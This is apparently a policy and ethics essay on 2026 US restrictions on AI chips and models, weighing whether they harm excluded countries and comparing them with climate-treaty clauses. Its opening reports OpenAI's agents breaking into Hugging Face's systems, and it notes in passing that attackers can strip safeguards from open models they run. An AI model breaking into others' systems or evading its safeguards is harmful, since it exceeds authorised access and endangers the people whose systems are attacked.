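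Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, had to defend itself without the best models in 2026, though not because of an export ban. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then turned to GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises work by the analyst firm RedMonk. So in an emergency, a weaker model that a defender can use without permission may be more useful than a stronger one that refuses to help. But Hugging Face has unusually skilled staff, and other defenders may benefit less from such a model. A critic of open release in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that hospitals can't adapt within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

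### Britain's dispute over testing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests powerful models before their release, so it needs access before any customer. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard reported that a British official had confirmed the request, and that the US wanted to make sure models were secure before partners received them. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

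On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again be able to test models before release. Asked whether this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Britain stood to lose mainly warning time. A government that sees a model some weeks before release can tell its banks and ministries what to prepare for. Other countries stood to lose too, because the institute publishes some of its findings and few of those countries could do the work themselves. Britain regained access within weeks of the first reports. Narayan gave some credit to a recent summit with King Charles III, which had brought ministers and technology executives together. Britain also had a close alliance with Washington and the world's best-funded institute of this kind, and most excluded countries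 have nothing comparable to offer.

Testing before release still doesn't reveal what companies discover with models they keep to themselves. In November 2026 Anthropic published mathematical results from unreleased Claude models, including a theoretical attack on the problems behind two new encryption standards. According to its statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), it had shown drafts to a group of outside cryptographers and to the US government. The attack poses no practical threat because it beats existing methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. If it had been a threat, the US government would have learned of it before most other governments.

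### How far behind the substitutes are

Foreign users could easily switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in June because the ban covered only two models. If the United States cut off foreign access to all its frontier models, they would have to rely mainly on open-weight models. The gap between those models and the frontier is a rough measure of what they would lose.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. On an index that combines many tests, the gap was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

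Several later comparisons estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI compared models on cyber tasks in July. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In October, Epoch AI published a separate index for cyber capabilities, which Barry uses in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Most recently, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the scores of the leading open models and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached them.

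| Estimate | Date (2026) | Compared on | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December | General capability | 93 days (177 for the best US open model) |

For general use, a lag of four months is still a fair estimate, though three may be closer at the moment. The lag in cyber capability is longer. AISI found that it had been between six and ten months but had since shrunk. Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's July range, so it is unclear whether the lag is still shrinking. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work at its release but "significantly less capable" than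 the strongest closed American models.

All these figures are backward-looking, but an excluded user wants to know how long the wait will be. Raschka's scores give a rough answer for Fable 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scores higher than Fable 5. If the June ban had been permanent, foreign users would have waited up to 148 days for an open model that good. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1, so they would still have been behind.

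### When a few months matter

A user who is always d months behind the frontier loses V(t) − V(t − d), where V(t) is what the best model is worth to that user at time t. Suppose each month of progress makes AI worth another $1,000 a month to a company. A four-month lag then costs the company $4,000 a month for as long as progress continues at that rate. But if the company only needs AI to summarise documents, better models soon stop adding much, and the loss nearly disappears once an open model can do the job.

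A lot of everyday work is probably of this second kind. RedMonk argues that a model only needs to be good enough to be useful. It thinks closed models reached that level in November 2025 and open models reached it by April 2026, or July at the latest. A clinic that wants help with its paperwork would have lost several months of convenience, and that loss would not recur.

Companies that compete directly can lose much more. If Siglia and an American rival bid for the same contract and the client wants the best software, Siglia could lose the whole contract because its model is slightly weaker. It would face the same disadvantage at the next bid, because frontier models keep improving. The lag could put Siglia out of business even though it hardly matters to the South African economy.

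A shorter lag between closed and open models both helps and harms an excluded country's cyber defence. Its defenders get a strong open model sooner, but so do attackers, who can easily bypass the safeguards on a model they run themselves. AISI warns that the shrinking lag gives defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A country shut out of the closed models already had almost no time to prepare.

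### What the lag leaves out

The estimates also assume that the user can run the best open model. Kimi K3, one of the strongest in September, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses 64 or more AI chips. Tom's Hardware notes that the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below. Users can rent access from a company that hosts the model, but that company can cut them off. A Malaysian or Brazilian university that wants to run Kimi K3 itself now needs a US licence for the chips, so chip controls make a lost model harder to replace.

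Open models take work to deploy even when the hardware is available. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports a Mozilla survey in which 51 per cent of developers who use open models get them into production, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. Mozilla mostly blames a lack of tools and trust. It campaigns for open models, so it has no motive to exaggerate their problems.

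The strongest open models are also overwhelmingly Chinese. A country that switches to them, or accepts the AI that Beijing offers developing countries, trades some of its dependence on Washington for dependence on China. This dependence is looser, because nobody can remotely switch off weights already downloaded. But users need new versions to keep up, and Chinese companies have started to attach more conditions. Moonshot AI tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, the main alternative would be the best American open model, and Raschka's figures suggest that the lag would roughly double to six months.

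## Whether withholding chips or models is a harm

Many people would say that Washington harmed Siglia with the June 2026 ban and merely failed to help the European banks that were hoping for Mythos. Others think that it owes neither of them anything, and they can argue as follows:

1. A state that withholds chips or models only declines to benefit other countries.
2. Declining to benefit someone is not harming them.
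3. Only harm calls for compensation.
4. So the state owes excluded countries no compensation.

The argument has some appeal. American companies spent a great deal to design the chips and train the models, and few people think an inventor owes money to everyone who wanted the invention. If Nvidia turned down a Brazilian company's order because another customer offered more, the company would have no claim against Nvidia.

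### Stopping someone else's sale

Suppose a Brazilian company orders 1,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and the Bureau of Industry and Security refuses the export licence. The US government has stopped a sale that both companies wanted. Because it never owned the chips, this is different from declining to sell them.

In ordinary morality, it matters who owns the resource being withheld. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a person whose accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give away 10 per cent of her income to save people in a poor village. If she phones to stop the payment, she lets the villagers die. If a neighbour intercepts the payment instead, he withholds money that isn't his. The philosopher Matthew Hanser calls this kind of act preventing people from being saved. He thinks it is normally no worse than letting them die, but that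 it is worse if the resource they need does not belong to the person who blocks it.

Defenders of the argument can answer that the US government, unlike a neighbour, makes the laws under which Nvidia operates and is elected by American voters. They can therefore treat the United States as a single agent that decides, through its government, what to do with what its people make. Nvidia publicly opposed the 2025 rule, but a country's decisions also bind the citizens who voted against them. This answer seems reasonable for an American company's own chips. It leaves the Brazilian company with a fairly weak claim, since that company has lost a willing supplier but nothing it already had.

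### Worse off than what?

Even a blocked sale harms Brazil only if it leaves Brazil worse off, and whether it does depends on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose that a year after the rule took effect, AI is worth $11 billion a year to Brazil. This figure and the others in the table are hypothetical.

| Baseline | Value of AI to Brazil at the baseline | Brazil's position under the rule |
|---|---|---|
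| The same year without the rule | $12 billion | $1 billion worse |
| The year before the rule | $8 billion | $3 billion better |
| A world without the United States | $4 billion | $7 billion better |
| What Brazil is entitled to, if that is free trade with willing sellers | $12 billion | $1 billion worse |
| What Brazil is entitled to, if that is a larger share of the gains from AI | $15 billion | $4 billion worse |

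A rule that withholds chips or models from Brazil causes it a loss if Brazil is worse off than it would have been without the rule. That loss does not show that anyone owes Brazil money. A bakery that loses half its customers to a new competitor is also worse off than it would have been, and nobody has to compensate it. The comparison should also include the rule's benefits to Brazil. If the rule costs Brazil $1 billion a year in lost access to AI but spares it $2 billion a year in expected damage from dangerous uses, Brazil is $1 billion a year better off overall.

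Comparing Brazil with its own past is a sensible test of harm for things that it had and lost. The test gives odd results for chips because AI is growing so fast. Even a rule that prevented three quarters of Brazil's growth in AI would count as harmless, since Brazil would still have more AI than the year before.

The comparison with a world without the United States, popular with people who think Brazil should be grateful, can wrongly classify letting someone die as killing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with an example from Shelly Kagan. A king's younger son squanders his inheritance, begs his elder brother, the new king, for food, and starves when the king refuses. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and eaten well. By this test the king killed his brother, although he clearly only let him die. The test can also excuse too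 much, such as torture by someone whose colleague would otherwise have done it.

It is also unclear whether to compare Brazil's situation with a world without the United States or with one where only the US Commerce Department is missing. In the first, Brazil would not have Nvidia's chips, though Japan or Germany might have built the industry instead and sold to everyone. In the second, Nvidia would sell Brazil its chips without a licence. The second comparison seems fairer, because the Commerce Department imposed the rule but did not invent the chips.

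The remaining baseline is entitlement, and this is where people really disagree. People who think Brazil has a right to trade with willing sellers will see the licence requirement as a harm, while those who think it has no claim on foreign technology will not. This baseline requires deciding what others owe Brazil before saying whether they have harmed it, so calling the requirement a harm cannot settle what they owe.

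The choice of baseline is also easy to manipulate. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the certain option was worded as "200 people will be saved", 72 per cent chose it over a gamble, but only 22 per cent did when it was worded as "400 people will die". Van Staden's word "embargo" suggests a loss, while a US official would probably describe the same event as not sharing a technology.

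### Doing, enabling and allowing harm

Many philosophers think that it takes more to justify doing harm than allowing it. Barry and Øverland, in *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), add a category between the two, which they call enabling harm. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, sets out their account with three cases about a cart on a hill:

- Sue pushes the cart, and it rolls down and injures Bill. She does harm.
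- The cart is already rolling, and Sue could put a rock in its way but doesn't. She allows harm.
- A rock is about to stop the rolling cart, and Sue takes the rock away. She enables harm.

In Barry and Øverland's terms, someone does harm if their action leads to the injury through a complete causal process. In simple physical cases, energy passes from the agent to the victim. When Sue takes away a rock that would have stopped a cart from hitting Bill, no energy passes from her through the cart to Bill, so she enables the harm rather than doing it. They argue that people must give up more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it. They also hold that someone who has enabled a harm must do more for the people in danger than a bystander must.

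The account fits cyber defence well. Suppose criminals are trying to break into a Kenyan hospital's network. If Washington never lets the hospital use Mythos, it is like Sue leaving the rock where it is. If Washington cuts off access while the hospital's staff are using Mythos to find flaws, it is like Sue taking the rock away. On Barry and Øverland's view, Washington would then owe the hospital more help than, say, Canada would, but less than the criminals would.

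Siglia's loss fits less well. The company lost work simply because the service had gone, whereas the cart was a separate danger that was approaching. A proposal by Timothy Hall, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, may suit this case better. Hall treats denying resources as its own category and thinks its seriousness depends largely on who has a right to the resource. That is plausible, but it leads back to the dispute about entitlement.

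Woollard doubts that energy is the right test. A new law or a bank transfer can be a link in an unbroken sequence even though no energy passes to anyone in the relevant sense. If an export order can also be such a link, the sequence runs from the Commerce Department's letter through Anthropic's switch-off to van Staden's 275 idle agents, and Washington did harm. Barry and Øverland do not try to cover such cases. *Responding to Global Poverty*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, raises another difficulty: how much cost someone must bear seems to depend on how far they caused the harm, so cost can hardly explain the distinction.

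Surveys by Barry and colleagues suggest that ordinary people do not agree about such cases either. They are much more likely to say that Sue did harm by taking the rock away if she knew that Bill would suffer badly and she could easily have left it. So people who think an export control is reckless will tend to call it a harm, and its supporters will tend not to. It would therefore be unwise to make a claim for compensation depend entirely on whether the control is called a harm.

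### Taking away what people already use

In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, McMahan (1993) distinguishes between doing harm and merely allowing it when someone withdraws help. On his account, a person merely allows the resulting harm if they provided the help themselves and it either needs their continued effort or has not yet started to work. Otherwise, they do harm.

A doctor who unplugs one patient from a respirator to save five others therefore lets the patient die. An enemy who removes a firefighter's net while someone is falling towards it kills that person. Applied to AI, the test separates cases that look alike:

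| What the supplier takes back | Already working? | Works without the supplier? | If the supplier takes it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips ordered but not delivered | No | Not yet | Allows harm |
| A model that customers use over the internet | Yes | No | Allows harm |
| Weights that a customer has downloaded | Yes | Yes | Does harm |
| Chips that a customer has bought and installed | Yes | Yes | Does harm |

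If Anthropic had closed Fable 5 because it was losing money, it would merely have allowed Siglia's loss, although it might have broken a contract. But Anthropic closed it on the orders of a government that had never provided the service, so by McMahan's test the June order counts as doing harm. Defenders of the order can again reply that the United States is one agent. McMahan does let people act on each other's behalf or as a team, so one firefighter may move a net that another put up. But Anthropic was carrying out the government's order against its own customers, so it is a stretch to call the two a team.

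If the order stopped Anthropic from sending Mythos to the European banks, it also blocked someone else's help to them, but the banks had built nothing on Mythos. Reliance is the main reason to treat Siglia differently. People who use a service stop looking for alternatives, promise work to clients and let old systems lapse, so losing it can leave them worse off than if they had never had it. This effect was probably small for Siglia after four days.

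The November 2026 rule's limits on chips already installed abroad are a clearer case of harm. A Malaysian company that already owns its chips is not having anything withheld from it by Washington. Woollard describes a similar case, in which a boulder is rolling towards Victor and Victor's own car is in its way. She argues that if Bob drives the car away, he harms Victor rather than just failing to protect him. Bob would have been free to move the car if it had been his own.

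Consent can change whether a restriction counts as a harm. According to National Law Review, sellers that ship chips without a licence must now warn the buyer that a later switch to restricted use will need US approval. A company that buys on those terms accepts the limit. Owners of older chips had no such warning, and they could point to official US advice that renting out computing power was outside export law. WilmerHale adds that the bureau had pushed for a new statute on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to regulate the service. An operator that relied on the advice and on this apparent gap in the law took a reasonable political risk.

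Reliance also casts doubt on the idea that only harm calls for compensation. If a builder promises to finish a house by June and does nothing, the customer is no worse off than if they had never met, yet the builder may owe damages because of the promise. The United States has promised excluded countries little. Semafor reported that in January 2025 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the rules would let the United States "continue to broadly share the benefits with partner countries". A written agreement on chip supplies would be a good basis for claiming compensation, but a press statement by an earlier administration is a weak one.

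### Chips made outside the United States

The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology, so the United States can also stop a Taiwanese company from selling to a Malaysian one.

US export law normally covers a foreign-made product only if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries. The foreign direct product rule applies regardless of the parts' value. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2026) sets out the version for advanced computing. It covers an AI chip or server on the control list if the product is the direct product of certain technology or software subject to US law, or if it comes from a foreign factory that is itself the direct product of such American technology or has a major component that is. Since advanced chipmakers depend heavily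 on American design software and machines, a chip with no American parts can still need the US government's permission.

This version of the rule applies to chips bound for any country, but not every sale needs a licence. The seller first works out whether US law covers the product, and then whether the buyer, use and destination require a licence.

A Taiwanese company selling AI servers to a Malaysian-owned data centre may have to wait for the US Commerce Department to approve the sale, even if both sides agree on everything. Chip designers can have the same problem with their own products. Under the November 2026 rule, factories anywhere need a US licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the designer has US approval or comes from a favoured group of countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israel is outside this group and predicts immediate disruption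 for Israeli designers without prior approval. An Israeli company could therefore need American permission to receive a chip that it designed itself and paid a Taiwanese factory to make.

When US restrictions apply to a Taiwanese factory, it is hard to describe them as the United States declining to share its technology. Even if we treat the United States as a single agent, the factory is not part of it.

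A better defence is that the Taiwanese factory accepted a condition. If a landlord lets a flat on the condition that the tenant does not sublet it, a would-be subtenant has no complaint. An American company could likewise sell a machine on the condition that its products do not go to certain buyers. This is a fair defence for machines sold after the rule was in force, but it works less well for machines the factory had already bought, because a seller cannot add a condition after the sale. The factory still needs American spare parts and software updates, and Washington could make those conditional. But claiming control over everything the old machines produce goes much further than threatening to stop future supplies.

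### Is there a right to trade?

Fabre's *Economic Statecraft* (2018) offers a reason to think that blocking sales of chips or models can wrong people. According to Christian Barry's review, Fabre derives a presumptive right to trade, including across borders, from rights to property and free exchange. Sanctions interfere with a relationship between consenting parties, so whoever imposes them needs a justification. The right to trade is a claim against outsiders who block a deal and doesn't oblige anyone to sell, so Nvidia may still refuse a customer.

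Fabre thinks states can often justify restricting trade. A regime that uses what it buys to violate human rights loses its grounds for objecting to sanctions, and so does a company that sells it the means. The same reasoning can justify restricting foreigners who trade with the regime. The measures must be necessary, proportionate and reasonably likely to work. Her book is about enforcing human rights, and its account extends easily to an AI restriction that protects people from mass killing, but not to one that protects Nvidia's market position.

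Innocent traders can lose out under Fabre's account too, because she believes that everyone must accept moderate burdens to protect other people's rights. A Brazilian university may therefore have to wait for its chips even though it has done nothing wrong. The delay would be permissible but still a real loss to the university, and whether it can ask for compensation is a separate question.

The evidence requirement is a more serious problem for chip rules. When states do not know whether sanctions will do more good than harm, Fabre prefers "very limited, highly targeted" ones, aimed at agents who demonstrably contribute a great deal to violations. Brazil's licence requirement fits this advice poorly because it does not rest on evidence of misconduct. A licence system that checks each buyer and approves most of them quickly would fit much better than a general refusal.

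Christian Barry is less sure that caution favours leaving trade alone. A government that permits trade with a violent regime also legally protects what its companies earn from that trade, so it contributes to what the regime does. Likewise, if Nvidia wanted to sell to a reseller known to supply a foreign army's weapons programme, Washington would contribute to harm whether it allowed or blocked the sale. This is a good argument for stopping known smugglers, but a much weaker one for restricting buyers about whom nothing is known.

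### Rules that other countries did not choose

The philosopher Thomas Pogge argued in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that rich countries harm the poor, as well as failing to help them, because their governments impose global rules that foreseeably leave huge numbers of people without what human rights require, although better rules are available. One of his examples is the rule that whoever seizes power in a country may sell its oil and borrow in its name. For Pogge, imposing such rules breaches a negative duty (a duty not to harm), which people usually take more seriously than a duty to help. *How Might Financial Aid Form a Part of the Negative Duty* applies similar reasoning to individuals, arguing that they owe financial aid as a remedy if they are culpable for the harm that global institutions do.

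Mathias Risse replied that the global order has coincided with enormous improvements in health and income, so it is hard to say that it has made the poor worse off. Pogge answers that the proper comparison is with a feasible alternative, not with the past. Barry and Øverland call this the feasible alternatives thesis. Alan Patten objected that Pogge can call the present rules harmful only because his fair alternative already includes substantial help for the poor. If so, what Pogge calls a duty not to harm is partly a duty to help. Others doubt that anyone can separate the effects of global rules from those of bad government at home.

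Some of these objections are weaker against chip rules. A six-month wait for a licence is easier to trace to the Commerce Department than poverty is to the world trading system. The alternative can also be a real policy, such as the 2025 rule, which would have let universities place small orders without a licence. The bureau evidently thought this safe enough. If it still is, universities now bear a burden that the bureau could have avoided without giving up any safety. The bureau might reply that smugglers would have combined many small orders, but it should then explain why it changed its mind.

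Pogge's argument covers only some of the losses. It concerns human rights, so it could apply to patients who go without treatment because a hospital cannot get computing power, but it would not apply to shareholders in YTL Power. Patten's objection also remains. If the better rule is better only because it gives poor countries more chips, it is a form of help, and its supporters have to justify it as such.

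### A supplier with no rivals

Suppose hospitals in Kenya have used one American model to read X-rays for ten years. It was cheaper and better than anything else, so the hospitals stopped training radiologists, and local competitors closed. The US government then orders the developer to withdraw the model.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that someone who owns the only desert waterhole that has not dried up may not charge thirsty travellers whatever he likes. But he thought that a researcher who invents a drug may refuse to sell it, because the researcher has taken nothing that others had before. A new AI model is much more like the drug, which counts in favour of the view that Washington owes excluded countries nothing.

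After ten years the comparison works less well. Kenya had radiologists when the model arrived, and now it has too few. Taking the model away would leave patients worse off than if it had never existed. Even on Nozick's fairly undemanding view, this looks like a loss the supplier helped cause. The Kenyan government shares the responsibility, since it could have kept training some radiologists. The supplier's share is larger if it encouraged the dependence, for instance by selling below cost until its competitors gave up.

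A monopolist is also more blameworthy if it stops others from building a substitute. The United States does this to China. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, extended controls on foreign-made goods to cover more of the equipment that chipmakers need. Nozick's researcher keeps his drug but does not stop others from looking for their own. The United States may have good reasons to hold China back, but it is doing more than keeping its inventions to itself.

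The government could instead let the Kenyan hospitals keep the model if Kenya voted with the United States at the United Nations. Kenya might be better off accepting than losing the model, so the offer benefits it relative to some baselines. Barry and Øverland think duties not to exploit people are usually weaker than duties not to harm them. *Exploiting disadvantage as causing harm* (2019) replies that exploitation can be a kind of harm. The reply is persuasive here because the government would be taking advantage of a need that its own order had made urgent.

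### When need is great and help is cheap

Refusing to help can be very wrong even if it harms nobody in the strict sense. Someone who lets a child drown to keep their shoes dry cannot defend themselves by saying they only declined to provide a benefit. In *Rich and Poor*, a chapter of *Practical Ethics*, Peter Singer denies that the difference between killing and allowing to die matters in itself, and concludes that affluent people must do far more about poverty. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels (1979) also defends treating the two as morally equivalent, and admits that the idea is radical. Even McMahan, after working out when withdrawing aid counts as killing, found it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than a whole human life.

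People who don't go as far as Singer can still agree with him about the easy cases. Suppose a hospital in a poor country wants one server with eight H100s. That is about 126,000 TPP, roughly 1 per cent of the computing power that a data centre may provide to restricted companies without a licence. The server costs the United States nothing, because the hospital pays for it. The only real downside of allowing the sale is the risk that the chips end up elsewhere, and for one server that risk is tiny. If patients would suffer without the server, refusing the licence is wrong, whether or not the refusal counts as a harm.

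A duty to help, unlike a duty to compensate, depends on need, so it gives a poor clinic a strong claim and a profitable Malaysian data-centre company hardly any, even if the company has lost more. Other rich countries have this duty too, including those that restricted nothing. They can often fulfil it with something other than AI, since a country with too few nurses, for example, might reasonably prefer nurses to chips.

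A restricting state cannot as easily leave the duty to help to others when it controls the only supply, and it is even harder to excuse if it blocks someone else's help. If a Japanese charity wanted to give the hospital the server and the US government refused permission, the government could not justify the refusal by citing the expense of helping. It would have to show that the server's eight chips would be dangerous in that hospital.

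## Common but differentiated responsibilities in climate agreements

Climate negotiators have argued for more than thirty years about how to share the cost of reducing a common danger. Their main answer is the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), under which every state must help but some owe more than others. A few little-known clauses in the climate treaties are closer to Brazil's situation because they concern countries that lose money from other countries' climate policies.

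### Why rich countries owe more

The principle goes back to two texts of 1992. Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* bases it on states' "different contributions to global environmental degradation". In it, developed countries acknowledge a responsibility of their own because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they command. Under Article 3.1 of the UN climate convention, reprinted in United Nations University's *The climate change convention*, developed countries should take the lead because of states' "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities".

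Common but differentiated responsibilities have two grounds, contribution to the problem and capability to pay. The United States owes more on both, since it has emitted a great deal and is rich. Singapore is rich but accounts for a tiny share of past emissions, while Ukraine emitted a lot through its Soviet-era factories but has little money to spare. The choice of ground matters for AI too, because a claim based on contribution requires establishing who created the risk, which is harder for AI than for carbon dioxide. A claim based on capability only requires establishing who can afford to pay.

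The United States accepted only capability as a basis for differentiated responsibilities. In a formal statement at Rio, it said Principle 7 described a leadership role that came from its wealth, expertise and industrial development, and denied that the principle implied any obligation or liability.

Article 4.3 of the convention obliges rich countries to provide "new and additional" money, including the full agreed cost of the emissions reports that developing countries must file. Under Article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on whether rich countries provide the promised money and technology. A poor country can therefore make its own efforts conditional on help. Brazil has less leverage over the chip rule because Washington can refuse a licence without Brazil's consent, although Washington wants Brazilian help in catching smugglers.

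### From fixed lists to national circumstances

The convention's Annex I listed the industrialised countries, including Russia and much of eastern Europe, and its shorter Annex II listed those that also had to provide funding. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for industrialised countries but not for developing ones.

The lists of countries with emissions targets became outdated. Singapore and South Korea had no targets, although they were already richer than several countries that did. China had none either, and within about ten years it was emitting more than the United States. The US Senate had anticipated this problem. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that set new limits for industrialised countries without also setting limits for developing countries in the same period. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

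The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target. It repeats the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and adds "in the light of different national circumstances", a phrase the United States and China had agreed on a year earlier. Circumstances change, so a country's responsibilities can grow as it gets richer without anyone amending a list.

The agreement still sets a higher standard for rich countries. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), a paper on Global South countries and catastrophic AI risk, notes that developed countries "should" lead with absolute, economy-wide emissions cuts, while the agreement only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets. The paper gives India much of the credit for keeping the principle in the text. "Should" replaced the "shall" of a late draft as a concession to the United States,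 whose officials feared that a binding duty would need the Senate's approval.

Many developing countries wanted the principle to rest on historical emissions. *Common but Different Futures* (Ray, 2022) reports that developed countries strongly opposed that language. An admission of fault could have exposed them to enormous claims, and they thought the accusation unfair. Todd Stern, the chief US negotiator at the 2009 Copenhagen summit, acknowledged his country's historic role but rejected any talk of guilt or reparations, because for most of the industrial era people did not know that emissions warmed the planet. Ignorance is a good defence for emissions in 1900, but a poor one for emissions in 2000, and it would also be a poor one for AI companies that publicly warn about the dangers of what they are building.

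When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, they recorded that its article on loss and damage from climate change provides no basis for liability or compensation. If Brazil invoked common but differentiated responsibilities against the chip rule, it would have a good precedent for asking rich states to do more, but not for demanding damages from them. Citing climate treaties to the United States would also be awkward, because it left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 and has announced that it will leave the UN climate convention as well.

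### When climate policy does the damage

In climate law, "response measures" are steps that states take against climate change, and the term usually comes up in discussions of their side effects on other economies. If Germany burns less coal, Colombia sells less of it. If rich countries tax flights, an island that depends on tourism loses visitors. The island did little to cause climate change and may well benefit from the tax's effect on emissions, but it still loses income. A country that did little to create AI risks but is harmed by a chip restriction is in much the same position.

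Several clauses deal with such losses:

| Clause | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Convention, Article 3.5 | Climate measures, "including unilateral ones", should not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably, or restrict trade in disguise |
| Convention, Article 4.8 | States must fully consider what developing countries hurt by climate change or by response measures need, including funding, insurance and technology |
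| Convention, Article 4.10 | States must take into consideration economies vulnerable to response measures, notably those that depend heavily on fossil fuels |
| Paris Agreement, Article 4.15 | States must take into consideration the concerns of the economies most affected by response measures, particularly in developing countries |

Article 3.5 concerns a measure's motive and fairness. If a similar clause covered AI, a chip rule that mainly protected an American lead in the market would probably violate it. The other three clauses apply even when a measure is sensible and its motive is honest.

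However, they require very little. A government can "consider" Colombia's losses without paying anything. The Kyoto Protocol went slightly further by requiring industrialised countries to strive to minimise the harm and by putting funding and insurance on the agenda, but it did not specify who should receive how much.

It is also hard to prove what a response measure has cost. A country's oil revenue falls when its customers tax petrol, but also when they have a recession or someone discovers oil elsewhere. A negotiating draft from 2000, published by the UNFCCC secretariat, notes "[with concern] the many [persistent] uncertainties" about these effects. The square brackets mark words that some governments had not accepted, so they disagreed even about whether the uncertainties were a concern. Malaysia would have similar trouble separating the cost of the chip rule from that of the Megaspeed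 scandal.

In 2018 governments set up the Katowice Committee, a group of 14 experts on response measures. It holds workshops and publishes technical papers on topics such as diversifying a fossil-fuel economy, retraining its workers, and modelling the effects of a policy abroad. It reports to a forum of governments. It has no fund, does not rule on claims, and cannot order a state to change its policy. Some of its advice may be useful to a finance ministry, but nobody seems to have received compensation under these clauses.

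### Why critics distrust the clauses

Oil exporters have made the most use of the clauses. Since the early years of the talks, Saudi Arabia and other members of the oil cartel OPEC have asked for help with the oil sales they would lose, and at times for compensation. Saudi Arabia's *Submission on Shared Vision* cites Articles 4.8, 4.9 and 4.10 and proposes that developed countries "shall" carry out their commitments in a way that minimises the harm to others. This would have turned a duty to consider that harm into a duty to limit it.

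Critics object that Saudi Arabia grew rich by selling a product that causes climate change, and that it can afford to adapt much better than most developing countries. They also suspect it of using the clauses to slow the talks. Article 4.8 made this easy because it lists nine groups of countries together, including small islands, countries prone to drought, and countries that depend on income from fossil fuels. Oil exporters worried about lost sales could therefore insist that help with adaptation advance only alongside work on response measures. This held up decisions that the poorest countries badly wanted.

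The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't count against the Colombian miner or the island hotel. A rule for AI could try to separate such cases. A Malaysian data-centre company that made its money by renting chips to Chinese developers is somewhat like an oil exporter, because the restriction aims to stop the business it depended on. A Brazilian university that has to wait for its chips is more like the island. If both had to rely on the same clause, the companies and the Gulf states would probably make most of the claims, and this would weaken the university's.

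### The EU's carbon border levy

The European Union makes its heavy industry pay for carbon dioxide emissions. A steelmaker abroad may pay nothing, which gives it an advantage and could move production out of Europe without reducing emissions. To prevent this, the EU created the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism without the agreement of exporting countries. The mechanism charges importers of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity a price linked to the one European producers pay.

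Suppose an Indian mill emits 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide for every tonne of steel, the EU's benchmark for that steel is 1.5 tonnes, and a certificate for one tonne of emissions costs €80. European steelmakers still get many of their permits free, so in 2026 the European importer may deduct 97.5 per cent of the benchmark from the mill's emissions. It then pays for about 1.04 tonnes of emissions, or €83 per tonne of steel. The free permits and the deduction shrink each year until 2034, when the importer would owe the full €200. The importer will probably pass part of the cost on to the mill by offering less for the steel.

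The charge applies to goods imported since 1 January 2026. Under amendments that the EU adopted in October 2025, importers start buying certificates in February 2027 and must settle their 2026 bill by the end of September 2027. The levy can therefore affect the prices exporters negotiate before anyone has paid it. The amendments also exempt anyone who imports less than 50 tonnes of most of these goods a year. The great majority of importers fall below that threshold, but about 99 per cent of the emissions remain covered.

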